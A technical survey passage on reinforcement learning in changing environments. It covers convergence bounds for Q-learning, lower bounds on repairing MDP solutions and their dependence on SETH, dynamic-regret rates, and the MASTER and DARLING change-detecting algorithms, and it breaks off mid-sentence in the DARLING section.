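$K$ is the Bellman operator, which takes a table and computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from it. $W_t$ is the noise, the difference between the sampled target and its average. Convergence follows from three conditions:

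- The noise averages zero, whatever has happened so far, and its variance stays bounded.
- For each entry of the table, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.
- $K$ is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, the shrinking property behind the main theorem about MDPs, so it has exactly one fixed point, $Q^*$.

The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the condition on sums. Their total grows without limit, so the table can reach the right answer from any starting point. Their squares add up to about 1.64, which makes the noise die out.

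If the rules change, $K$ becomes a different operator $K_t$ at each step. Each $K_t$ is still a contraction with factor $\gamma$, and the noise still averages to zero around the current rules. But the operators no longer share a fixed point, so the table has no single target to converge to. The shrinking step sizes that remove the noise also make the agent less and less able to respond to changes. After 1,000 tries of an action, a step size of 1/1,000 moves its entry only a thousandth of the way towards the target under the current rules.

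### How far the fixed point moves

Suppose the rewards change by at most $d$ and the transitions stay the same. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the operators before and after, $Q_1^*$ and $Q_2^*$ their fixed points, and $\Delta$ the largest gap between the two tables. Then

$$\Delta = \|K_1Q_1^* - K_2Q_2^*\| \le \|K_1Q_1^* - K_1Q_2^*\| + \|K_1Q_2^* - K_2Q_2^*\| \le \gamma\Delta + d,$$

and therefore $\Delta \le d/(1-\gamma)$, which is Csáji and Monostori's bound. The gap reaches this size when every reward rises by $d$, because the values then rise by $d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a shift of 0.01 in the rewards moves the values by 1.

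Changing every reward by the same amount does not change which policy is best, but it can still mislead a learner. Suppose every reward falls by 0.01, and the agent's usual action in some state was better than the alternative by 0.5. The agent keeps updating its estimate for the usual action, which drifts down by up to 1, while its estimate for the alternative stays the same. For a while, the worse action therefore has the higher estimate.

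Changes in transitions matter more than changes in rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 100. If each step now carries a 0.5% chance of moving to a state with no reward from then on, the value drops to 67. Csáji and Monostori's bound for transition changes has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator, and here it allows a drop of 99.

The same bounds also hold for the value of any fixed policy. So if an agent keeps using the old best policy after a reward change, it falls short of the new best value by at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$, because its own value can fall by $d/(1-\gamma)$ while the best achievable value rises by as much. With $d = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is a loss of at most 2, when rewards between 0 and 1 allow values up to 100.

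When the rules alternate, the estimates can move far outside the range between the fixed points. Csáji and Monostori give a counterexample with two functions on the number line. Applied repeatedly on its own, one converges to 1 from any starting point and the other converges to −1. Applied in turn from 0, they produce 1.9, −3.61, 5.149 and eventually a swing between about 19 and −19. Each function moves a point to the opposite side of its own fixed point, at nine tenths of the previous distance from it, and alternating the functions makes the jumps grow.

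A Bellman operator cannot jump like this, because raising the estimates it starts from never lowers its result. Alternating between rules can still push values outside the range they have when either rule is fixed. Suppose a robot moves between rooms X and Y. Under rule 1, going from X to Y earns a reward of 1 and the door out of Y is locked. Under rule 2, going from Y to X earns a reward of 1 and the door out of X is locked. If either rule holds forever, the robot collects at most one reward, so neither room is worth more than 1. If the rules alternate at every step, a robot that starts in X under rule 1 earns a reward every time, which is worth 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

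### The two corridors, solved

In the corridor problem, corridor A delivers a parcel with probability 0.8 and corridor B with probability 0.4, until the two swap at trip 1,000. The robot sends 5% of its trips through whichever corridor looks worse. There is only one state, so the choice of corridor doesn't affect the delivery chances on later trips, and the table can just estimate the two success rates. The calculation below tracks how the estimates change on average.

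Suppose first that the step size is $1/n$, where $n$ counts the trips through that corridor. Each estimate is then the plain average of all results so far. At the swap, the robot has made 950 trips through A and 50 through B, with averages of 0.8 and 0.4. After $n$ more trips the averages are

$$\text{A: } \frac{800 + 0.4n}{1000+n}, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{400 + 0.8n}{1000+n}.$$

They are equal at $n = 1000$. The robot needs as many trips to change its preference as it had made before the swap, so if the swap had come at trip 10,000, it would need another 10,000. More exploration does not help. If the robot tried the worse-looking corridor 20% of the time, it would have more new results for B but also more old ones for them to outweigh, and it would still need 1,000 trips.

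A constant step size of 0.1 gives recent results more weight. Each trip through a corridor removes a tenth of the error in its estimate. The robot takes A on 95% of trips, so on average the error for A shrinks by a factor of 0.905 per trip, while the error for B shrinks by only 0.995. The estimates meet when

$$0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.905^n = 0.8 - 0.4 \times 0.995^n,$$

which happens after about 23 trips. At that point both estimates are 0.44. The robot has tried B about once since the swap and still badly underrates it, but its estimate for A has collapsed. Compared with a robot that changes its preference at once, the one with the constant step size loses about 8 parcels, and the one with plain averages loses about 360.

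The constant step size has a price even if nothing ever changes. Let $v$ be the long-run variance of the estimate and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single result. Each update multiplies the old error by $1-\alpha$ and adds $\alpha$ times fresh noise, so

$$v = (1-\alpha)^2 v + \alpha^2\sigma^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2.$$

More data never reduces this error. For corridor A, where $\sigma$ is 0.4, the choice looks like this:

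| Step size | Trips needed to change preference | Lasting standard deviation of the estimate for A |
|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | 1,000 | None in the limit (0.013 at the swap) |
| 0.01 | 232 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.23 |

At a step size of 0.5, the noise in the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.37, almost as large as the true difference of 0.4. A robot using this step size would often choose the wrong corridor even if the building never changed.

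A purely greedy robot, which always takes the corridor with the higher estimate, would on average never switch. Its estimate for A falls towards 0.4 from above without reaching it, and its estimate for B stays at 0.4 because the robot makes no trips there. In a real run with a constant step size, noise would push the estimate for A below 0.4 fairly soon. But this depends on luck, because if B's last few trips had failed and left its estimate at 0.1, the wait could be very long. Greedy learning can also fail when the rules are fixed. In a simulation in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025), Q-learning in an ordinary MDP did not converge once the experimenters removed all exploration.

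### What can still be proved

For changes that stay small forever, Szita, Takács and Lőrincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs*, show that Q-learning ends up close to the right answer. An ε-MDP has a fixed base MDP, and at every step the actual transition probabilities for each state and action differ from the base by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. With the usual decaying step sizes, the table eventually stays within

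$$\frac{2\gamma M\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

of the base MDP's $Q^*$, where $M$ is the difference between the largest and smallest entries of $Q^*$. The idea of the proof is to pair each real transition with an imaginary one from the base MDP. The two can agree at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the time, and when they disagree the target is off by at most $\gamma M$. The average push away from $Q^*$ is therefore at most $\gamma M \varepsilon$, and bootstrapping amplifies it.

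At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the table ends up within 0.18$M$ of the true values. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 1.98$M$, which is useless because a table with every entry set to the middle of the range is never wrong by more than $M/2$.

Csáji and Monostori extend the result to rewards and require the changes to be small only in the long run, so any finite number of large changes is allowed. This covers the single swap in the corridors. If the rules after the swap are the base MDP, the theorem proves that Q-learning with plain averages converges to the correct new values. The theorem concerns only the limit, which the 1,000 trips of wrong choices do not affect. If the deviations shrink to zero over time, convergence is exact, as *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) also proves.

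When the environment keeps changing by realistic amounts, the bound can be very large. *Distributed Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies it to a routing problem with trip data from Chicago. The largest reward was 128.6 and $\gamma$ was 0.8, so no value could exceed 643. Adding one day's trips changed the model enough to make the bound 12,828.

Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, allow changes of any size. Their environment is in effect a hidden-mode MDP of the kind Choi and colleagues studied, and it may switch modes at every step. They prove that Q-learning with decaying step sizes converges if the agent follows a fixed policy and tries every action in every state under every mode infinitely often. It converges to the optimal Q-table for an averaged MDP, which weights each mode's rules by the share of time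 the environment spends in that mode.

Estimates that converge to an average can still lead to poor decisions. If the corridors swap back and forth with a 1% chance before each trip, both estimates converge to 0.6 and the robot has no reason to prefer either corridor. It delivers 60% of its parcels, fewer than a robot that kept up with the swaps would deliver.

The averaging formula also seems to need a condition that Amiri and Magnússon do not state: the current mode must be independent of where the agent is. In the two-room example, if the rule flips before 99% of steps instead of all of them, each rule holds half the time, and each room is worth 5 in the averaged MDP. But the robot's moves soon synchronize with the flips, so it is in the paying room 99% of the time and its estimates settle near 9.9. (The theorem also requires that the robot can reach every room under each rule, which a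 tiny chance of a stray move would ensure while barely changing the numbers.) The formula is safe if there is only one state, as in the corridors, if the modes differ only in their rewards and the switching does not depend on the agent, or if the environment draws a new mode independently at every step.

Amiri and Magnússon justify ignoring the modes by proving that, in the worst case, no method can identify the current mode better than guessing. In that case, all modes have the same transition rules and the history contains no rewards. This is a weak reason to give up on detection in general, because the rewards in the corridors reveal the current mode.

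### When the new rules are known

So far the agent has had to discover the change. Suppose instead that it has the exact new rules and only has to compute the new solution. If one transition out of a billion has changed, one might hope to repair the old solution with a little work instead of solving the whole MDP again.

Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, studied how much computation it takes to repair a solution when an MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a fixed number of steps $H$ changes. They consider the smallest possible change, in which all the probability of reaching one next state moves to another, for one action in one state. Even this can alter the best action in almost every state, so keeping a complete written-out policy up to date takes a lot of computation. They therefore require only an approximate value for the starting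 state.

Their theorem is that even this requires, per change, time of order

$$(SAH)^{1-o(1)},$$

where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as the problem grows. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, $SAH$ is a billion, roughly the work of solving the MDP from scratch when each action has few possible outcomes. The bound is on the average over a long sequence of changes, so some individual changes may be cheap. It applies even to an algorithm that only has to tell a value above $H/4$ from a value below $H/100$.

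The theorem is conditional on the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which is about the $k$-SAT problem. In $k$-SAT, the input is a formula made of clauses with at most $k$ variables each, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments of $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. Under SETH, no algorithm can reduce this exponent by the same fixed fraction for every $k$, so for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $k$ for which $k$-SAT takes more than $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps.

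The proof turns a hard problem about sets into a sequence of small changes to an MDP.

1. The input is two collections of $n$ sets, $B_1, \dots, B_n$ and $C_1, \dots, C_n$, whose elements come from a small common pool. Either some $C_j$ lies entirely inside some $B_i$, or every $C_j$ shares only a tiny fraction of its elements with every $B_i$. Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams proved in 2017 that, under SETH, telling the two cases apart takes time $n^{2-o(1)}$, about as long as comparing all pairs.
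2. In the MDP, the agent first chooses one of the sets $B_i$ and moves to a random element of it. If that element belongs to the current set $C$, the agent goes on to a state that pays 1 per step for the second half of the run. The value of the starting state therefore depends on the largest overlap between $C$ and any $B_i$.
3. An opponent now changes the MDP so that $C$ is $C_1$, then $C_2$, and so on. Replacing one set by the next takes only a few changes, because the pool is small. After each replacement, the value of the starting state reveals whether the current $C$ lies inside some $B_i$.
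4. About $n^{1+o(1)}$ changes thus answer a question that takes $n^{2-o(1)}$ time, so the average change must cost at least $n^{1-o(1)}$. Spreading the sets over all the states, actions and steps makes $n$ about as large as $SAH$.

One try may succeed too rarely to change the value noticeably. If $C$ has 10 elements and lies inside a $B_i$ with 100, a random element of $B_i$ is in $C$ one time in ten. Papadimitriou and Peng therefore stack copies of the construction so that an agent that misses can try again. With ten tries, the agent succeeds at least once 65% of the time, for a value of about $0.33H$, while tiny overlaps still give almost no value.

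Updating a solution is much easier when the change only adds an action. Papadimitriou and Peng give an algorithm that keeps the value accurate to within $\varepsilon$ and takes time of order $H^5/\varepsilon^3$ per added action, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. For $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is about 100,000 steps. The agent can ignore a new action, so adding one can only raise values. The algorithm passes a change on to earlier states only when a value has risen by more than $\varepsilon/4H$. No value can exceed $H$, so this happens at most $4H^2/\varepsilon$ times per state. Changes to existing actions can raise and lower values indefinitely, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

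Even when actions are only added, keeping the value accurate to within about $1/T$ over $T$ additions still takes time close to $T$ per addition under SETH. Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting from scratch, as some learning algorithms already do, may often be better than repairing the solution. Their bounds apply to MDPs written out in full, but they conjecture that something similar holds when a function such as a neural network represents the values.

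### The refutation of the hypothesis

SETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that solve $k$-SAT, for every fixed $k$, in time $2^{o(n)}$, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) without human input. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from smaller factors. Shorter proofs followed. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes one of them, an elementary 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

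This leaves Papadimitriou and Peng's lower bounds without support. They proved that fast repair is impossible unless SETH is false, and SETH is false. Their reduction is still valid, so a fast way to repair MDPs would still give a fast way to solve the problem about sets, but the reason for believing that problem is hard is gone. Their algorithm for added actions does not depend on SETH and is unaffected.

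The refutation does not supply a fast way to repair an MDP. The reductions go from SAT to sets to MDPs, so a fast method for MDPs would give a fast method for SAT, but not the other way round. The refutation also does not make SAT easier at any size a computer can handle. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the published parameters that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment if the input has fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, found that for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

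These MDPs are much smaller than that. The standard reduction splits a formula's variables into two halves and lists all the assignments to each half, so $n$ sets correspond to a formula with about $2\log_2 n$ variables. An MDP with $SAH$ of a billion corresponds to a formula with about 60 variables, on which OpenAI's algorithm is brute force.

### Whether another conjecture can carry the bound

Complexity theorists are looking for replacements for the hypotheses that no longer hold. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. Many older results carry over with slightly weaker exponents.

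A lower bound of $2^{v^{1-\varepsilon}}$ on the time for SAT with $v$ variables cannot restore the bound for MDPs. The reduction turns a formula into $n = 2^{v/2}$ sets, so the lower bound on the time for the sets is only $2^{(2\log_2 n)^{1-\varepsilon}}$. For large $n$ this is less than the time it takes to read the input. A bound such as $n^{2-o(1)}$ needs an assumption that fixes the constant in the exponent, as SETH did.

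The orthogonal vectors conjecture is a better candidate. Given two lists of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones, the problem is to find one vector from each list such that no position has a 1 in both. Checking all pairs takes about $n^2$ steps. The conjecture is that no algorithm solves the problem in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, even when the vectors are only a constant multiple of $\log n$ long. SETH implies this conjecture, but Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that the new algorithms are not known to refute it. Other results originally based on SETH have already been derived from this kind of conjecture. For example, a lower bound for finding small dominating sets in a graph also follows from a version with more than two lists.

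Part of the MDP bound also follows from the orthogonal vectors conjecture. A set $C$ lies inside a set $B$ exactly when $C$ shares no element with the complement of $B$, so deciding whether any $C_j$ lies inside any $B_i$ is the orthogonal vectors problem. Padding with extra elements gives all the $B_i$ one size and all the $C_j$ another without affecting the answer. Solving the MDP with a single try then answers the question, provided the algorithm can distinguish a complete overlap from one that misses a single element. If each $B_i$ has $b$ elements, the starting values in these two cases differ by $H/2b$, and $b$ is of order $\log n$. So if the conjecture is true, keeping the starting value accurate to within about $H/\log(SAH)$ takes nearly $SAH$ time per change.

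Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem is stronger because it covers algorithms whose error can be a constant fraction of $H$. Its proof relies on the wide gap between complete overlap and tiny overlap, and the 2017 theorem that creates this gap assumes SETH. The 2017 proof begins by splitting a formula into two lists of partial assignments, which is already a form of orthogonal vectors, so it looks possible to start from the orthogonal vectors conjecture instead. Until someone writes out that version, no lower bound based on the conjecture alone applies to a method that tolerates errors of 10%.

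There is some direct evidence for the conjecture. The best known algorithm's advantage over checking all pairs vanishes as the vectors get longer relative to $\log n$. Chukhin also proves, without unproven assumptions, that constant-depth circuits need at least $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates to solve the problem for somewhat longer vectors. These circuits are networks of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers, and they are much weaker than an ordinary computer.

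However, related conjectures have been refuted. In the same month as SETH, researchers refuted the conjecture that finding three numbers that sum to zero takes essentially $n^2$ steps, with an algorithm that takes about $n^{1.9992}$. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted the hyperclique hypothesis, which concerns dense patterns in generalised graphs. Like orthogonal vectors, these problems had gone years without improved algorithms.

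## How much data a changing environment costs

Papadimitriou and Peng gave the agent the new rules and studied only how long it takes to compute the new solution. Usually an agent has to learn the new rules from experience, and every change makes some of its earlier experience misleading. Researchers have proved lower bounds on how much reward the agent loses as a result, and unlike the bounds on computation, these do not rest on a conjecture.

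### Measuring the loss and the change

Liu and colleagues' example of a success rate redrawn at every step showed that an agent cannot always avoid dynamic regret, the reward lost against an oracle that always plays the currently best policy. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, divide a run into $T$ rounds, each of which may be a single step or a whole episode, and define dynamic regret as

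$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(f_t^* - R_t\big),$$

where $f_t^*$ is the expected reward of the best policy in round $t$ and $R_t$ is the reward the agent receives. If the corridor robot takes A on all of its first 2,000 trips and the swap comes after trip 1,000, its dynamic regret is about 400 parcels.

The regret depends on how much the environment changes, and there are two common ways to measure that. One is the number of change points, $N$. The other is the variation budget, $V$, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Ortner, Gajane and Auer, in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compute it separately for rewards and transitions:

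$$V^r = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} \big|r_{t+1}(s,a) - r_t(s,a)\big|, \qquad V^p = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|P_{t+1}(s'|s,a) - P_t(s'|s,a)\big|.$$

The swap in the corridors has one change point and a reward variation of 0.4. If the two success rates crossed over smoothly over 1,000 trips, the variation would still be 0.4, but there would be 1,000 change points. Below, $V$ is the sum of $V^r$ and $V^p$.

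### The price of restarting

Suppose an agent deletes everything it has learned every $W$ steps and starts again. It loses reward in two ways.

The agent has to relearn which actions are good in each window of $W$ steps. After $n$ tries of an action, the average result is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so within $W$ steps the agent cannot reliably distinguish two actions whose rewards differ by less than about $1/\sqrt{W}$. It can lose up to $1/\sqrt{W}$ of reward per step by choosing the worse one, or $\sqrt{W}$ per window. Over all $T/W$ windows, the total loss from relearning is about $T/\sqrt{W}$.

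It also learns from results that are already out of date. If the rules vary by $V_i$ during window $i$, early results can mislead the agent by about $V_i$ on each of the $W$ steps. Over all windows this adds up to $VW$. The regret is therefore roughly

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{W}} + VW.$$

A longer window makes the first term smaller and the second larger. They are equal at $W = (T/V)^{2/3}$, where the regret is $2V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

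For a million steps and $V = 1$, the best window is 10,000 steps. Relearning and drift each add about 10,000 to the regret, for a total of order 20,000. Restarting every 1,000 steps would raise the total to about 33,000, and restarting every 100,000 steps would raise it to about 103,000. In an environment that never changes, the agent needs no restarts and its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the numbers of states and actions.

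No algorithm can improve on the rate $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in general, and a small example shows why. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.50, and a hidden coin toss every 10,000 steps decides which is which. Over a million steps, the variation is at most 0.99. If the agent tries each action 5,000 times between tosses, the difference between the two average rewards has a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the difference it is trying to detect. Those trials take all 10,000 steps, and the next coin toss makes the results useless. An agent that guesses at random loses an average of 0.005 per step compared with always choosing the better action, or 5,000 in total, and a better agent avoids only a fraction of that loss.

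Regret is lower when changes are few and the agent knows when they happen. It can then restart at each change point, and each of the $N+1$ segments adds regret of about $\sqrt{T/(N+1)}$, for a total of $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$. With one change in a million steps, that is about 1,400. If the agent knows only that there will be one change, and restarts on a schedule, the change can cause high regret throughout a whole window. The drift term becomes $NW$, and the regret is again of order 20,000. Wei and Luo observe that fixed windows and fixed discount factors have the same weakness. Knowing when to restart thus reduces regret by a factor of about 14 here, which is the reason for trying to detect changes.

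### Steady drift

The figure of 20,000 assumes that the total variation stays at 1 however long the run lasts. In many environments it grows with time. If the rules drift at a steady rate $v$ per step, then $V = vT$ and the regret is

$$2(vT)^{1/3}T^{2/3} = 2v^{1/3}\,T.$$

This is linear in $T$, so the loss per step never shrinks. At a drift of one millionth per step, the agent loses about 0.02 per step after a million steps and the same after a billion. The best window stays at 10,000 steps because the environment has changed too much for older data to help. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, conclude that under gradual, continuous change an algorithm can have sublinear regret only if the change dies out fast enough.

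An agent can reach any accuracy with enough data in a fixed environment, but steady drift limits its accuracy, and only slower drift or faster learning raises that limit. The loss per step scales with the cube root of the drift rate, so slowing the drift by a factor of 1,000 reduces the loss by a factor of 10.

### Windows and scheduled restarts

Ortner and colleagues turn the derivation into an algorithm for MDPs by adapting UCRL, a method for fixed MDPs that makes optimistic assumptions about whatever it has not yet learned.

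1. For each state and action, the algorithm counts its visits and computes the average reward and the frequency of each next state.
2. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate. The interval is wide for actions it has rarely tried, and the algorithm widens it further by the variation expected during the current phase.
3. Among all the MDPs that fit inside the intervals, it finds the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows the best policy for that MDP. If the optimism was justified, the agent earns a lot. If not, the disappointing results narrow the intervals.
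4. When the visits to some state and action have doubled, it recomputes the intervals and the policy.
5. At the end of phase $i$, after about $i^2/V^2$ steps, it deletes all its counts and begins again.

With $V = 1$, the phases last 1, 4, 9 steps and so on, reaching about 21,000 steps by step 1,000,000. Their length matches the best window to within a constant factor, and the algorithm does not need $T$ as an input.

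Ortner and colleagues prove that with probability $1-\delta$ the regret is at most

$$74\,V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,D\,S\sqrt{A\log(16S^2AT^5/\delta)},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. $D$ is the diameter, the expected number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. The rate is the best possible, but the constants are large. For 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 10, $V = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound after a million steps is about 940 million, though with rewards between 0 and 1 no agent can lose more than a million. It falls below $T$ only after about $3 \times 10^{15}$ steps.

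A sliding window discards old data gradually instead of in phases. The algorithm computes its averages from only the latest $W$ steps, dropping the oldest result at each step. Discounting has a similar effect without storing the results. At each step, the algorithm multiplies all its old counts by a factor just below 1. A factor of 0.9999 gives a memory of about 10,000 steps. Both methods avoid the sudden loss of data that a restart causes, but the agent must keep retrying actions that looked bad because it gradually loses the evidence against them.

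Sliding windows cause a problem in MDPs that does not arise in bandits. Combining data from before and after a change can produce estimates of an MDP that never existed, in which some states look much harder to reach than they ever were. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu's 2020 algorithm widens the confidence intervals for the transitions by an extra constant, so that the optimistic plan can assume an easier route. Wei and Luo attribute the algorithm's slower rate, $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, to this constant.

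For environments that run in episodes, Mao and colleagues (2021) use Q-learning, which doesn't model transitions. Their method adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and clears its table of Q-values on a schedule. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, the table has 100 entries, whereas a transition model would need 1,000.

| Algorithm | Response to change | Must know in advance | Growth of regret | At $T = 10^6$, $V = 1$ |
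|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortner and colleagues | Scheduled restarts | Variation in each phase | $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Cheung and colleagues | Sliding window | Total variation | $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 32,000 |
| Cheung and colleagues, self-tuning | Sliding window of varying length | Nothing | $V^{1/4}T^{3/4} + T^{3/4}$ | 63,000 |
| Mao and colleagues | Scheduled restarts | Total variation | $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |

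The last column again omits all other factors. The self-tuning version runs a bandit algorithm on top of the learner to choose the window length, and trying out bad lengths adds the $T^{3/4}$ term.

Rewards and transitions may also need different windows. Chen and Luo, in *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, study an agent that pays a cost for each step until it reaches a goal. They prove that over $K$ episodes its regret must in the worst case grow like

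$$\big(B\,S\,A\,T_*\,(\Delta_c + B^2\Delta_P)\big)^{1/3} K^{2/3}.$$

$B$ is the highest expected cost of reaching the goal under the best policy, $T_*$ is the longest average time that policy needs to reach the goal from the start, and $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_P$ measure how much the costs and transitions change. If $B$ is 10, a change in the transitions counts 100 times as much as an equal change in the costs. The paper's simpler algorithm therefore keeps separate counts for costs and transitions and deletes them on separate schedules.

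### MASTER

All the scheduled methods depend on knowing in advance how much the environment will change, which is usually impossible. Wei and Luo designed their algorithm, MASTER, to work without this knowledge. It can run any learning algorithm that is designed for a fixed environment and is optimistic in the way UCRL is, and it restarts that algorithm whenever one of two tests detects a change.

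An agent can easily miss an improvement in an option it rarely tries. Suppose corridor A still delivers 80% of the parcels sent through it, but corridor B improves from 40% to 100%. A robot that nearly always takes A sees nothing unusual. MASTER addresses this by running extra copies of the learner that start from scratch and so try everything again.

MASTER works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. At the start of a block of length $2^n$, it divides the block into pieces of length $2^m$ for every $m$ from 0 to $n$, and randomly decides whether to start a fresh copy of the learner on each piece. For a typical learner, the probability is about $\sqrt{2^m/2^n}$. A block of 1,024 rounds always has one copy that spans the whole block, and on average it has 2 copies of length 256, 4 of length 64 and 32 of length 1. When several copies overlap, the shortest one chooses the actions and learns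 from them, while the others pause. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, and long copies can detect small ones. The copies of each length add about the same total regret. For example, four copies of length 64 have a regret of about 8 each, or 32 in total, the same as a single copy of length 1,024. Checking every length therefore increases regret by only a logarithmic factor.

In a fixed environment, an optimistic learner's estimate is at least as high as the reward of the best policy. This gives the two tests:

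- **Improvement test.** When a copy finishes, MASTER compares its average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. If the reward is higher by a set margin, something has become better.
- **Shortfall test.** At every round, MASTER compares the average reward since the start of the block with the average optimistic estimate. If the reward is lower by more than ordinary learning would explain, something has become worse.

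If either test fires, MASTER deletes everything and goes back to blocks of length 1. Wei and Luo's theorem gives a regret of order

$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{(N+1)T},\;\; V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\Big\}$$

up to logarithms, with no advance knowledge of $N$ or $V$. These are the best possible rates even for an algorithm that knows both numbers. For MDPs that run on without episodes, the result requires knowing a limit on the diameter, and without it the regret has an extra $T^{3/4}$.

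### Two objections to MASTER

The paper contained no experiments. Gerogiannis and colleagues showed in 2024 that in practice the tests almost never have a chance to fire. The margin in the improvement test, for a copy of any length up to $T$, is at least

$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\log(T/\delta)}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. For a million rounds this is more than 15. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference it is compared with cannot exceed 1. The margin drops to 1 only at $T = 1.24$ billion, and that assumes the most favourable $\delta$. For a bandit with two actions and the settings Wei and Luo propose, the figure is 143 billion. The margin in the shortfall test is a third as large, which by the same arithmetic allows it to fire from about 80 million rounds. Below these lengths MASTER is just a learner with random restarts.

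The regret bound has the same problem. With its constants and logarithms included, it is at least

$$24\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\log(T)\,\sqrt{T}\,\big(1 + 15\log T\big).$$

At a million rounds this is about 1.4 billion, and it stays above $T$ until $T$ is about $4 \times 10^{14}$. A program that ran 1,000 rounds per second would need more than 12,000 years to get there. MASTER is not unusual in this respect, since Ortner and colleagues' bound also needs an enormous number of steps to become informative. MASTER's tests are a more serious problem. The algorithm uses their thresholds while it runs, so a loose constant in a test stops it from detecting anything, whereas one in a proof does the agent no harm. In simulations of bandits with abrupt changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues found that methods based on standard change-detection statistics consistently beat MASTER.

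In *DARLING*, the same group (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) reports an error in Lemma 17 of Wei and Luo's paper. The regret bound depends on this lemma, which concerns how long MASTER waits before it starts a copy that will notice an improvement. The lemma uses the original coin-toss probability even though it conditions on the block still running. Gerogiannis and colleagues object that whether a block is still running depends on the coin tosses, since the copies started by those tosses can trigger the tests that end it. They doubt that the error is easy to repair. Wei and Luo do not appear to have published a reply.

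The objection looks less damaging than Gerogiannis and colleagues suggest. The coin that decides whether a copy starts at round $t$ affects nothing before round $t$, and whether the block is still running at round $t$ depends only on earlier tests. Knowing that the block has survived therefore does not change the odds for that coin. A smaller dependence remains because the lemma also has a condition on the optimistic estimate at round $t$, and a new copy starting at that round would change the estimate. Leaving that round out and waiting for the next possible start seems to remove the dependence with little loss. Until someone writes the corrected proof, it is safer to treat the theorem as unsettled than as refuted.

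### DARLING

Gerogiannis and colleagues propose a replacement, also called DARLING, for environments that stay fixed between abrupt changes. Like MASTER, it wraps around a learner made for fixed environments and restarts that learner after a change. But it looks for changes in the rewards and transitions themselves, whereas MASTER looks for rewards that conflict with the learner's predictions.

DARLING collects the data for its tests in probing episodes, scheduled at regular intervals. In these episodes the agent picks every action at random, and DARLING doesn't pass the results to the learner. For each combination of state, action and step within the episode, DARLING keeps a list of rewards and, for each possible next state, a list of ones and zeros recording whether the agent went there. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, that makes 100 lists of rewards and 1,000 lists of transitions.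 Whenever it adds to a list, DARLING checks that list for a change in the average.

The check splits a list of $n$ results at every possible point $t$ and computes

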